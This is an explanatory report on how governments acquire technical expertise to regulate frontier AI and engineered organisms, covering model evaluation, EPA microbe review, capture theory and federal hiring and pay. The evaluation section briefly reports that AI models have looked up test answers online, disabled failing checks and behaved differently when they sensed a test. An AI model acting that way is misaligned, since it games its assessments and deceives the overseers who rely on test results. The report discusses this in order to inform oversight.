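# Technical expertise inside government for regulating AI and biotechnology: hiring, borrowing and short training courses

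## What technical expertise in government is for

Technical expertise in government is the scientific and engineering knowledge that public bodies use to write rules for a technology, decide individual cases under those rules and check that companies obey them. Governments now need a lot of this expertise to regulate frontier AI and synthetic biology. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Synthetic biology means the design and construction of biological parts, genomes or whole organisms, often from DNA ordered from a manufacturer. In both fields, most of the people who understand the technology work in companies and universities, and officials have to judge what those people make.

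In-house expertise is the technical knowledge held by a public body's own employees. The body gets the rest from contractors, advisers or the firms it regulates. How much technical knowledge an official needs depends on the job, and two regulatory tasks show the range.

### Judging whether a new AI model is safe to release

A company that wants to release a new model argues that it is safe enough and offers test results in support. In the European Union, the company makes this argument to a regulator in writing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way for makers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, in which they send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. In the United States, developers voluntarily give models to the Center for AI Standards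 and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations.

An official begins with the developer's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Under the EU code, the developer's report must justify that claim and give the conditions under which the justification would fail. Developers must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. To follow the argument, the official has to know roughly how companies train models, what a safeguard is (such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests), and why a later change, such as access to new tools, can make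 an earlier assurance invalid. A policy analyst who has studied the field a little could have this knowledge.

It is harder to tell whether the tests measure the danger. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test. In chemistry, for example, a regulator cares less about a model's exam marks than about "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions, developed by the company Scale AI with CAISI, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Models generally got about half of them right, and the best about two thirds. A chemist has to judge whether a score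 of two thirds means that a novice could make something dangerous. Someone also has to make sure that the models did not see the questions in training, which would inflate their scores.

A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. Elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, involves rewriting the instructions, adding tools, allowing more computing time and often removing safeguards. Under the EU code, developers must match the effort of the people who might misuse the model, and developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or missing safeguards. Elicitation also inflates the score if testers adjust their instructions on the same questions that produce it, so the network recommends holding back a separate set of questions, typically 20 to 30% of the total. People learn to spot such faults by running models themselves, and those with this experience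 work at AI companies, at independent testing firms, in universities and in a few government institutes.

Someone has to read the record of what a model did during a test. Models have searched for the answers online or disabled the checks they were failing, and some behave differently when they detect signs of a test. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, gave the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which only the full record of its steps would reveal. EU developers must supply at least five random samples from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. A fault that spoils one transcript in twenty will be absent from all five about three times in four, so an official has to know enough to ask for the rest.

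Test scores also need checking, because a test is a sample of questions and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. NIST researchers used 22 frontier models and three common tests to show how a statistical model that also estimates the difficulty of each question can estimate this uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. A good statistician could do this work without a background in AI.

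Government also has to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under the EU code, the developer sets its own risk thresholds and decides whether the model stays within them, and the AI Office has to judge whether that reasoning is sound. Testers can estimate a risk, but how much risk the public should bear is a legal and political question, and the senior official who decides it will usually rely on other people's accounts of the tests.

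Officials need technical knowledge to judge AI developers' tests because AI evaluation has no set procedure like the one for car crash tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Officials must therefore weigh each developer's tests on their merits, which takes more knowledge than following a checklist.

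### Judging an engineered microbe or a DNA order

Suppose a firm adds a foreign gene to an alga so that it produces an industrial oil. Several US agencies share the regulation of biotechnology, largely according to a product's use, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates this one under the Toxic Substances Control Act. That law excludes food, drugs, cosmetics, medical devices and pesticides (McClung, EPA presentation, 2024).

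The EPA's reviewer must first decide whether the alga counts as "new". Under EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology; Final Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1997), a microorganism is new if somebody has deliberately combined genetic material from organisms in different genera (a genus is the rank just above species). Adding a gene from another species in the same genus therefore does not make the alga new. The reviewer needs to know a little law and a little taxonomy to apply this rule. The rule uses genus as a convenient dividing line, but a gene from a close relative can be more harmful than one from a different genus.

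If the alga is new, the firm must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacture, a period that the agency can extend to 180 days, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. The notice describes the original organism, the genetic construction and the traits of the result. Each part calls for a different specialist:

- Someone who knows algae has to say what the original organism is and whether it or its relatives make toxins. EPA's *Algae Supplement* (2020), the agency's guidance on such cases, puts taxonomy at the head of its list of useful information.
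- A molecular biologist has to work out what the inserted gene does, and whether it could pass to other microbes.
- An ecologist has to judge whether the alga would survive outside its tank or pond, often from laboratory data that only partly resemble a lake.

EPA scientists then decide whether the planned use may present an "unreasonable risk", a legal phrase that no experiment can define. Few people could do all of this alone. An agency might employ the specialists, call in a university's algae expert for one case, or accept the firm's claims when agency staff cannot check them.

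DNA orders pose a related problem, but they have to be judged faster. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA, and a careful manufacturer compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. A harmless sequence can match, because many genes in a dangerous bacterium have ordinary functions and occur almost unchanged in its harmless relatives. A dangerous order can also go undetected if the customer divides it among suppliers or asks for a sequence that resembles nothing in the database. The manufacturer therefore also has to ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

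Officials' job is to decide which sequences screening should flag, how short a fragment is worth screening and what a manufacturer should do about a suspicious customer, and then to test whether the screening works. They rarely see individual orders. They need people who know pathogens and people who write sequence-matching software for the work on sequences, while judging customers is closer to police work.

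### Who needs to know what

Legislators decide whether a review is compulsory, what a regulator may demand and how long the review may take. Their staff draft the legislation and brief them. Senior officials set priorities and sign decisions, line regulators review the files, and technical testers run the experiments.

Even legislators' work requires technical knowledge. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a US bill of November 2026 that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful AI model, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The EU code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most kinds of model test. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the first period allows one round of testing and hardly any time for a second. A staff member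 who did not know how long tests take could write a deadline that lets models through unexamined.

In *Build the Biotechnology Workforce of the Future*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, reported that very few officials at assistant secretary level or above have training in biotechnology or the life sciences. It also reported that only a small fraction of members of Congress are trained scientists and that many federal workers last studied biology in high school. The commission argued that officials need a general understanding of the concepts to design or run biotechnology policy. Gaining that understanding takes much less training than learning laboratory skills.

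*Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) reported a similar view from a closed meeting of practitioners, that government needs programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understand AI, in addition to engineers. The word "expertise" covers all of these people, but what they can do differs greatly, so it helps to distinguish four levels of knowledge.

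| Level | With an AI model | With an engineered alga | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Knows what a safeguard and uplift are | Knows what a genus and a toxin are | Legislators, and everyone else who handles the subject |
| Judging an expert's argument | Asks whether the testers removed the safeguards before they reported a low score | Asks why the firm expects the alga to die outside its pond | Legislative staff and senior officials |
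| Checking a result | Reads the transcripts and recalculates the score | Reanalyses the survival data | Line regulators |
| Producing a result | Designs and runs a new test | Runs the survival experiment | Technical testers |

A person's level of expertise can differ from field to field. An excellent virologist may know only the basic terms of AI, and a statistician who rechecks the score on a chemistry test may be unable to judge whether the questions were any good.

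Boot camps, intensive courses of a few days such as those Stanford University runs for congressional staff, aim to teach vocabulary and the beginnings of how to judge an argument. Learning to produce a result takes a career, and learning to check one usually takes years of practice. The EU code suggests qualifications for members of a model-testing team such as a doctorate or equivalent research experience, and three years of work in a directly relevant field. Someone who cannot check a result can still try to judge an argument by asking who paid for the result, whether other specialists agree and whether the expert has answered the question, but it is far from clear how well this works when the expert is mistaken or has something to sell.

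### Three remedies and the evidence about them

Governments that lack knowledge at one of these levels can hire, borrow or train. Hiring means taking specialists on as employees. Borrowing brings in specialists for a limited time or from outside, as fellows, advisers, reservists or secondees (staff lent by another employer). It can also involve whole institutions. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposed that federally funded research centres assess the government's own standards for evaluating frontier AI. Training means teaching officials and legislators already in post, in a boot camp or over a longer period. The White House plan *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2024) combined all three, with new AI staff, fellowships of a year or two, and separate courses for general staff,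 leaders, buyers, technical workers and recruiters.

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether such measures work. Theory can show why a shortage of specialists would arise if people respond to pay, careers and information as the theorist assumes. Personnel records show how many specialists a government hired, what it paid them and how soon they left. A case history can show that something happened at least once and trace how it came about. Attendance lists and feedback forms show who came to a course and whether they liked it. A randomised trial can show that a course changed whatever the researchers measured, among the people who took part. Studies of later official decisions can show whether trained officials act differently in their real work, though the officials who chose to take the training may already have differed from those who didn't.

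Officials who volunteer for a course on AI are probably keener on the subject than their colleagues, and would know more about it a year later with or without the course. Researchers therefore run randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who attends. Suppose 100 officials apply for 50 places and the organisers draw lots. Six months later all 100 sit the same test, and those who got places average 65 marks while the others average 60. Because the lottery is likely to spread keen and indifferent officials evenly between the groups, the best estimate of the course's effect is five marks. If individual scores typically lie about ten marks from the average (the standard deviation), the effect is half a standard deviation, which can be compared with results from trials that used other tests. The trial also needs enough people, because with ten in each group, luck alone could easily produce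 a gap of five marks.

Training is often not assigned at random. Researchers may then use difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. For example, a ministry might train its northern office in spring and plan to train its southern office in autumn. Between winter and summer, the share of faulty applications caught rises from 40% to 55% in the north and from 45% to 52% in the south, which is still untrained. The north gained 15 percentage points, while the south gained 7 for reasons unrelated to the course, so the estimated effect of the course is 8 points. This estimate assumes that both offices would have improved by the same amount without the course, which cannot be confirmed from the figures. If the northern office also got a better manager that spring, part of the 8 points would be due to the manager.

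## Theories of why governments lack experts and what the lack costs

Theorists have given two main reasons why public bodies have few experts. Officials may have too little to gain from learning the technical side of their work, and those who do learn it may get better job offers elsewhere. Other theories deal with what happens when a regulator knows less than the firms it oversees. Most of these theorists were thinking of bureaucracies in general, or of banks after the 2008 financial crisis, so their arguments need some adjustment to fit AI models or engineered microbes.

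### Why an official would bother to become an expert

Much of what a good regulator knows has little value outside the agency. An official may spend years learning how an agency keeps its records and how its past decisions fit together. If the agency then dismisses the official or overrules whatever they propose, the official gains nothing from that effort. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) modeled mathematically which officials would make the effort despite this risk.

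The model has a legislature and an official and runs for two periods. In each period the official chooses a policy, *x*, and the result is *y* = *x* + *ω*, where *ω* is a shock that nobody controls. Becoming an expert takes effort, but an official who has done so sees the shock before choosing. The legislature decides how much discretion the official has, meaning how far the official may move from the legislature's default policy. Officials are either "zealots", who care about the result and want a somewhat different one from the legislature, or "slackers", who care only about pay. Both types could earn more outside government in the second period.

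In a simplified version with invented numbers, the result is the policy plus a shock, which is +5 or −5 with equal chances. The legislature wants a result of 0 and the zealot wants 2. If nobody knows the shock and the policy stays at 0, the result misses the legislature's target by 5. An expert zealot who may choose any policy from −5 to 5 will choose −3 when the shock is +5, for a result of 2. When the shock is −5, the zealot wants to choose 7 but is limited to 5, for a result of 0. The legislature's average miss falls from 5 to 1, and so does the zealot's, a gain of 4 per period for each.

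If expertise costs the zealot 6, it isn't worth acquiring for one period but may be for two. Suppose that government pays 1 less than outside work in the second period, that the zealot has a chance *p* of keeping the job, and that any replacement would have no expertise. The zealot then gains 4 in the first period and, with probability *p*, another 3 in the second. Acquiring expertise is worthwhile only if 4 + 3*p* is more than 6, so the chance of keeping the job must be above two thirds. Without discretion, it is never worthwhile, however secure the job. A slacker gains nothing from better results and so never acquires expertise.

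In the full model, either nobody becomes an expert and officials carry out orders until they leave, or only the zealots become experts and stay. No other outcome is possible. The traditional ideal of the civil servant, an expert with no stake in the policy, cannot arise because people without a stake have no reason to learn. Gailmard and Patty concede that it could arise if zealots and legislators wanted exactly the same thing, but consider this exceptional.

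A legislature may have good reason to do without experts. If a policy's effects are easy to predict, expertise adds little. If officials' views are far from the legislature's, it may lose more by giving them discretion than it gains from their knowledge. Officials also fail to develop expertise when their jobs are insecure, when public pay is too far below pay outside government, or when the knowledge is too difficult or expensive to acquire.

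At least one historical case fits poorly with the claim about job security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how an expert named Uhler came to lead the US Steamboat Inspection Service at a time when politicians gave thousands of Post Office jobs to loyalists. Politicians took it for granted that an expert should run the service. One agency doesn't refute the model, though, and steamboat engineers could also find work outside government, so Uhler didn't need the promise of a long public career to make learning the field worthwhile.

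### Skills that other employers want

Skills in machine learning and molecular biology are also marketable, and Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to knowledge that loses at least some of its value when an official leaves. They say the wider labour market supplies the incentive to learn fully portable skills. This difference may help to explain an observation in Senate testimony by Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer. *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (Pahlka, 2024) points out that government has built up deep expertise in its own purchasing rules, which look as mysterious to an outsider as the workings of an AI model. Far more employers outside government want someone who can train a model than want an expert on federal purchasing rules.

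When skills are portable, the difficulty is recruiting and keeping people who already have them. Public pay scales are usually compressed, meaning salaries vary less than they would in private firms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency pays each of its five data scientists $150,000. Their best outside offers are $120,000, $150,000, $180,000, $240,000 and $400,000, and each values public work as much as an extra $50,000 a year. Anyone whose offer exceeds $200,000 leaves, so the agency loses the two people other employers want most.

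The agency could keep the fourth person by raising everyone's pay to $200,000, but it would then spend an extra $150,000 a year on the three who would have stayed anyway. A private firm would match only the fourth person's outside offer. The fifth person would leave either way, unless that person cared far more about the work than the others did.

This reasoning assumes that outside offers reflect the skill the agency needs. They may instead reflect something else, such as a talent for selling products, in which case the agency loses less than the salaries suggest. Under a flat pay scale, training can also make officials harder to keep, because a course that makes an official better at evaluating AI models also raises the official's outside offers. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended the theory of slackers and zealots to cover this problem. In their model, too, the right wages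 and promotion standards can persuade motivated officials to learn and stay, even though nobody can write a contract that rewards good work or stops politicians from meddling. But the policies that achieve this depend heavily on whether an agency's expertise sells well outside government. A single pay and promotion system for the whole government is therefore unlikely to suit both a benefits office and an AI testing centre.

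### What a less skilled reviewer costs

How much an agency should spend to keep an expert depends on how much better the expert's decisions are. In an example with invented numbers, a regulator approves or rejects new products, one in ten of which is unsafe. Approving a safe product gains society 10, approving an unsafe one loses it 100, and rejecting a product yields 0.

Suppose 90% of products are safe, approving a safe product gains 10, and approving an unsafe one loses 100. A regulator who approves everything averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 per case, and one who rejects everything gets 0. A skilled reviewer who catches 80% of unsafe products and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones gains 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 from safe products and loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 from unsafe ones, for an average of 6.1 per case. A weaker reviewer who wrongly rejects just as many safe products but catches only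 30% of unsafe ones averages 8.1 − 7 = 1.1.

The skilled reviewer is thus worth 5 more per case. If that reviewer costs 50 more a year, the agency needs ten cases a year to recover the extra cost. An agency with two cases a year would not recover it unless more was at stake in each. Below a catch rate of 19%, a reviewer with this rate of false rejections does worse than banning everything.

These results depend heavily on the starting numbers, as the table shows.

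| Average result per case | Approve everything | Reject everything | Skilled reviewer | Weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −1 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| An unsafe product loses only 10 | 8 | 0 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| One product in 1,000 is unsafe | 9.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Nine products in ten are unsafe | −89 | 0 | −17.1 | −62.1 |
| An unsafe product loses 1,000 | −91 | 0 | −11.9 | −61.9 |

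When unsafe products do little harm or are very rare, even the skilled reviewer does worse than automatic approval, because the loss from rejecting safe products exceeds the harm prevented. When most products are unsafe, a ban does better than either reviewer. Expertise is most useful between these extremes, where the choice between approving and rejecting is close and a reviewer can tell safe products from unsafe ones.

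The last row matters most for frontier AI and engineered organisms, where people disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be. If an unsafe product loses 1,000, catching 80% of unsafe products is no longer good enough, and approving any product makes sense only if the reviewer catches at least about 92%. A government that fears a catastrophe therefore has to find exceptionally good reviewers or forbid the product. Hiring somewhat better reviewers would not change what it should do.

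### Depending on the industry for information

A regulator without a skilled reviewer can ask the firm whether its product is safe, but the firm's interests differ from the public's. In the starting case above, suppose the firm keeps the whole gain of 10 from a safe product but bears only 40 of the 100 lost on an unsafe one. If the regulator approves everything, the firm makes 9 − 4 = 5 per product while society loses 1, so the firm has good reason to call every product safe.

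The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a formal theory around this dependence. McCarty's 2011 blog post, *New Working Paper*, summarised the argument that policy will tend to favour the regulated industry where policymaking is complex. In the published model, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn about this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.

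A tougher agency can discourage a firm from regulating itself. If their aims differ, the firm invests less in self-regulation for fear that the agency will use the results against it. An AI developer might likewise avoid testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities, since the results could give a regulator grounds to block a release. An agency with in-house experts could run its own tests and rely less on the developer's, but it would still depend on the developer as long as the developer controlled access to the model.

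*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) describes another way a firm can use its superior knowledge to get what it wants from a regulator. In its model, a bank looks for arguments against stricter regulation. Sound banks find good arguments more easily than risky ones, so a good argument is some evidence that a bank is sound. Some regulators, however, cannot follow the most complex arguments. Because their future salaries depend on seeming able, they pretend to understand and let the bank avoid the stricter regulation.

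In the paper's numerical example, half the banks are sound, and a regulator should leave a bank alone only if it is at least 60% likely to be sound. If banks are no more sophisticated than the less able regulator, 60% of those it leaves alone are sound. As banks become more sophisticated, that share falls towards 50%, and the regulator might as well ignore their arguments.

In the theoretical model, the less able regulator decides as well as the expert when careers aren't at stake. This regulator admits to not understanding an argument and asks for a simpler one, which is just as informative in the model. The harm therefore comes from regulators pretending to understand. However, a simple argument may not exist for a frontier AI system. An official who asks for a plain explanation of why the system is safe may receive one that leaves out whatever makes it dangerous.

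Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simplifying the rules, narrowing the gap in skill and pay between regulators and banks, or protecting regulators from career pressure. American politicians had a similar debate after the financial crisis. McCarty (2013) recounts in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* that some reformers wanted to restructure the banks and others wanted the government to keep out, but a middle group that wanted more capable agencies seems to have won. Simple rules, such as the EPA's genus test for new microbes, reduce the need for experts but lead to some bad decisions.

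People often call all of this regulatory capture, which loosely means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. In a review of a book by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, Wallach quotes a stricter definition, under which regulation must repeatedly depart from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An official who approves a file out of embarrassment may not be captured in this sense. The distinction matters in practice because a ban on gifts and favours would not help an official who cannot follow the file.

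### Experts who come from the industry, or hope to join it

One objection to hiring experts is that many come from the industry and may share its views. The legal scholar James Kwak, in an interview with ProMarket, calls this cultural capture. Industry can sway regulators through prestige and information, without paying them. Kwak thinks many financial regulators before the 2008 crisis sincerely believed in what they were doing.

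A biased expert may still be better than an impartial novice. Suppose the skilled reviewer in the example recognises 80% of unsafe products but, out of sympathy with the industry, rejects only half of those. The reviewer then stops 40% of unsafe products and yields 2.1 per case, against 1.1 for the weaker reviewer. The novice does better if sympathy leads skilled reviewers to pass two thirds of the unsafe products they recognise. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* gives a further reason to tolerate some influence. In its model, an industry that has a chance to win a regulator over produces more information in the attempt, so complete immunity from capture is not always best.

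Experts may also hope to work for the industry later. The movement of people between regulators and regulated firms is known as the revolving door, and the usual suspicion is that officials go easy on future employers. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) showed that officials who want industry jobs also have a reason to acquire skills that are useful in regulation, and may regulate more aggressively to show them off. A law review article, *The revolving door*, adds that officials may want to increase demand for the services they will later sell, for example by bringing more enforcement cases, which would not necessarily serve the public.

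Evidence from the United States gives some support to both sides. Federal officials paid above a certain salary face extra restrictions when they leave. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports that personnel records from 2004 to 2021 show an unusual number of people just below that salary in 33 agencies. So officials do protect their chances of an outside job, though this alone doesn't show that they regulate more gently. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* examined top staff at 12,869 firms and found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing someone who had left a regulator within the past two years. That advantage looks like the result of recent contacts, but a recent official also has up-to-date knowledge of how to write a bid.

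Banking studies fit the more favourable theory better. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, we would expect more regulators to leave when enforcement was slack. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi prefer a "schooling" explanation, in which regulators gain knowledge that banks want to buy. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, a study of executives between 2001 and 2015, found that a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced that it was hiring a former regulator. Investors would welcome either expertise or favours, so the rise alone does not show which explanation is right.

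Banning officials from moving to private jobs would make hiring harder for an agency that cannot match private salaries. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that officials may accept lower pay because they expect a good private job afterwards. They accept that a ban could stop capture but prefer conditional restrictions, which leave skilled officials some attractive options. A total ban might well deter the applicants an AI testing body most needs.

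### Values, and the power to act

Another objection is that elected politicians should make decisions about risk, however little science they know. The worked example supports part of this, because a reviewer's skill can't establish that one unsafe product is as bad as ten safe ones are good. Experts who choose those weights privately are making a decision that isn't theirs to make. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the people with the strongest views are the ones who become experts, which makes this concern more serious.

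But politicians who set the weights still need to know how often the reviewers err. If they believe that reviewers catch 95% of unsafe products when reviewers actually catch 80%, they may allow a product they would otherwise have banned. Reviewers' own values can also affect their findings. A reviewer who privately thinks the harm is ten times worse than the legislature does will find more borderline products unsafe, and an outsider would have trouble telling this from technical judgement. It therefore probably helps if reviewers state their risk estimates separately from their recommendations.

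Experts also achieve little if they cannot act on what they know. Pahlka told the Senate about Jez Humble, an early recruit to a federal technology team, who tried to buy cloud computing, which is billed by use. The contracting officer insisted on a fixed quantity and, after more than two hours, explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually succeeded, but it took far more time and money than necessary, and he spent most of his government career on disputes like this.

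The same arithmetic applies to a safety reviewer. If the agency follows the skilled reviewer in only one case in four, chosen at random, and approves the rest automatically, the average result falls from 6.1 to about 0.8. A weaker reviewer with the final say would do better, at 1.1. In Gailmard and Patty's model, authority also helps attract experts, so an agency that ignores its specialists may soon have fewer of them.

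### Which predictions can be tested

The claim about pay is the easiest to test. If compressed pay scales drive out the most marketable people, officials in fields with high private salaries should resign more often than colleagues on the same grade in other fields, and the difference should grow when private salaries rise. Personnel records can show whether this happens, although they rarely contain the offers people turned down.

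Researchers could test the claim about job security when a government removes protection from some posts but not others. If the claim is right, specialists who lose protection should put less effort into learning the job, or leave sooner, than specialists in similar posts who keep it. But governments seldom change job security alone. A new administration that weakens it may cut specialists' discretion at the same time, and the comparison would then measure the combined effect of both changes.

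McCarty's prediction is harder to check. A researcher could measure whether agencies adopt the industry's preferred rule more often on complex subjects. But the industry is sometimes right, so agreement with it shows bias only if someone can establish independently what the better rule would have been.

An experiment could test Hakenes and Schnabel's account more directly. Researchers would give reviewers files with deliberate errors and make some files, chosen at random, needlessly complex. They would record who finds the errors, who asks for a clearer explanation and who approves without comment. They could also tell half the reviewers that their superiors will see the results. If worries about their careers matter, those reviewers should ask fewer questions about the complex files than the others do.

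Such an experiment would also replace the invented 80% and 30% with real figures. Ordinary agency records cannot provide them, because a product that the agency rejects never reaches the market, so nobody finds out whether it was safe. Losses from the worst products are even harder to estimate because disasters are so rare.

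## What hiring, pay and turnover records show

Parts of the theory about pay and job security can be checked against personnel records. The most detailed records come from the US federal government, which has its own hiring rules and pay scales, so the figures below apply only there. One example of how the rules work is NIST's February 2026 advertisement for a "Member of Technical Staff" at CAISI, who would design and run tests of American and foreign AI models and explain the findings to officials.

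### From vacancy to first day

A federal manager needs permission before filling a post. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes how permission became harder to get. President Trump froze most civilian hiring on 20 January 2025 and later extended the freeze to mid-October, with exceptions for areas such as national security. An October 2025 order then required each agency to set up a committee to approve every vacancy.

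The agency's staff next analyse the job's tasks and place it in an occupational series, a government-wide group of similar jobs with the same minimum qualifications. NIST put the CAISI post in the information technology series. Applicants therefore had to show "customer service" and "attention to detail" in IT-related work, as well as a year's experience in machine learning or software engineering. They could not qualify through a doctorate, although their doctoral research might count as experience. A CAISI vacancy for an evaluator of biological AI models, which FreshGovJobs copied from the official site, had the same IT requirements and also required research in biological AI.

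These classifications can hide a job from the people it would suit. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* gives the example of a technical AI policy job titled "IT Specialist", which many technologists would pass over. NIST seems to have noticed the problem. Its *Apply on USAJobs* web page advertises for an "AI Research Scientist", with "IT Specialist" in brackets.

Most federal jobs are in the competitive service, where applicants compete under common rules. Until 2025 many agencies asked applicants to rate their own skills, often from 1 to 5, and ranked them by their answers. Unless somebody checked, a good machine-learning researcher who modestly claimed a 3 for most skills would rank below a weaker applicant who claimed a 5 for everything. According to rebuilding.tech, personnel staff with no background in the field screen applicants for 90% of open positions,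 partly by looking for similarities between the résumé and the job description. An applicant who knows this can copy the description's phrases. Personnel staff also apply veterans' preference, a legal advantage for former members of the armed forces, and then send the manager a list of eligible candidates, known as a certificate.

Since May 2025, agencies have needed special permission to use self-ratings for anything beyond checking minimum requirements. They must also include at least one other assessment, such as a work sample or a structured interview. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, estimates in its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) that agencies used assessments of actual competence for about 20% of positions in fiscal year 2024. It wants them to do so for every position in 2027. Most job announcements must also include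 four essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would advance the president's policy priorities. NIST did not require or score the answers, but it asked CAISI applicants to certify that they had not used a language model to write them.

CAISI avoided much of the competitive hiring process by using direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some steps where candidates are scarce. Everyone who met the minimum requirements went to the hiring manager, without ranking or veterans' preference, though the job stayed in the competitive service. Direct hire makes it easier to choose among applicants, but it doesn't give people a new reason to apply. Agencies can also use the excepted service, which covers positions that Congress, the president or OPM has removed from the competitive system. For these positions, they can usually approach a particular candidate and make an offer.

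A successful CAISI applicant must pass a drug test and a check on suitability for federal employment. Jobs that involve classified information also require a security clearance, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists among the main causes of delay. The new employee may then have to serve a trial year, after which the job ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. NIST can extend the appointment to four years without another competition.

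If Gailmard and Patty are right about job security, evaluators on these terms should put little effort into learning how CAISI itself works.

### What the government can pay

NIST offered between $121,785 and $197,200 a year for the CAISI post, according to a copy of the notice on FreshGovJobs, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The upper figure is the highest salary on NIST's 2026 pay chart for Washington. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) compares federal pay with that of AI companies, where the median software engineer earns more than $500,000 a year. That is about $300,000 more than the top NIST salary. Mahmood took the median from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and such packages often include shares whose value may fall.

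Agencies can narrow the gap a little with annual bonuses. Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, explains that these can be up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. Another rule generally limits total pay to the top rate for senior officials, which FederalPay's *Executive & Senior Level Pay Tables* lists as $253,100 for 2026. An employee on $197,200 would reach that limit with a 28% bonus and would still earn about half as much as the median engineer at an AI company.

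Some senior scientific posts have higher limits. In agencies with an approved system for appraising performance, salaries for these posts can reach $228,000 and total pay can reach $292,300 (Federal Register, 2026). OPM can also permit "critical position pay" above the usual limits. An agency that used all these options might keep an evaluator who cared about public work and had a modest outside offer, but it could not match the largest packages, such as the one worth as much as $1.5 billion that Meta reportedly offered a single recruit.

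Comparisons with AI company salaries probably overstate the pay that many useful recruits would give up. A university statistician may have no offer near $500,000, and biologists work in a different labour market. But people with recent experience of eliciting dangerous abilities from frontier models are often the ones AI companies most want to keep.

For these people, owning shares can be a bigger obstacle than salary. A CAISI recruit must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Federal officials generally may not work on matters that would affect their own finances, so an evaluator who owns shares in an AI developer may have to sell them, obtain a waiver or avoid working on that developer's models. An evaluator who cannot test the leading models is of little use to CAISI. Mahmood reports that AI experts often hesitate to join government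 because they would give up private income and have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, but does not say how many refused for this reason.

The government has relaxed its position for one group, managers who take leave from private companies to join the US Tech Force, a hiring programme launched in December 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the Justice Department approved a plan in March 2026 to let these managers keep their deferred compensation, which worried ethics experts. A manager whose later payout depends on a company's success has a personal interest in how the government treats that company. The plan may well bring in people who would otherwise refuse, but it risks the divided loyalty that the disclosure rules exist to prevent.

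### How long it takes

Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, according to the latest official figure from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM's target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days. Technical posts seem to take about as long to fill. An audit described in FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog's own timeframes, OIG finds* found that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) took an average of 105.4 days to hire 45 IT managers and specialists in fiscal year 2024, about 11 days more than OPM's goal for such jobs.

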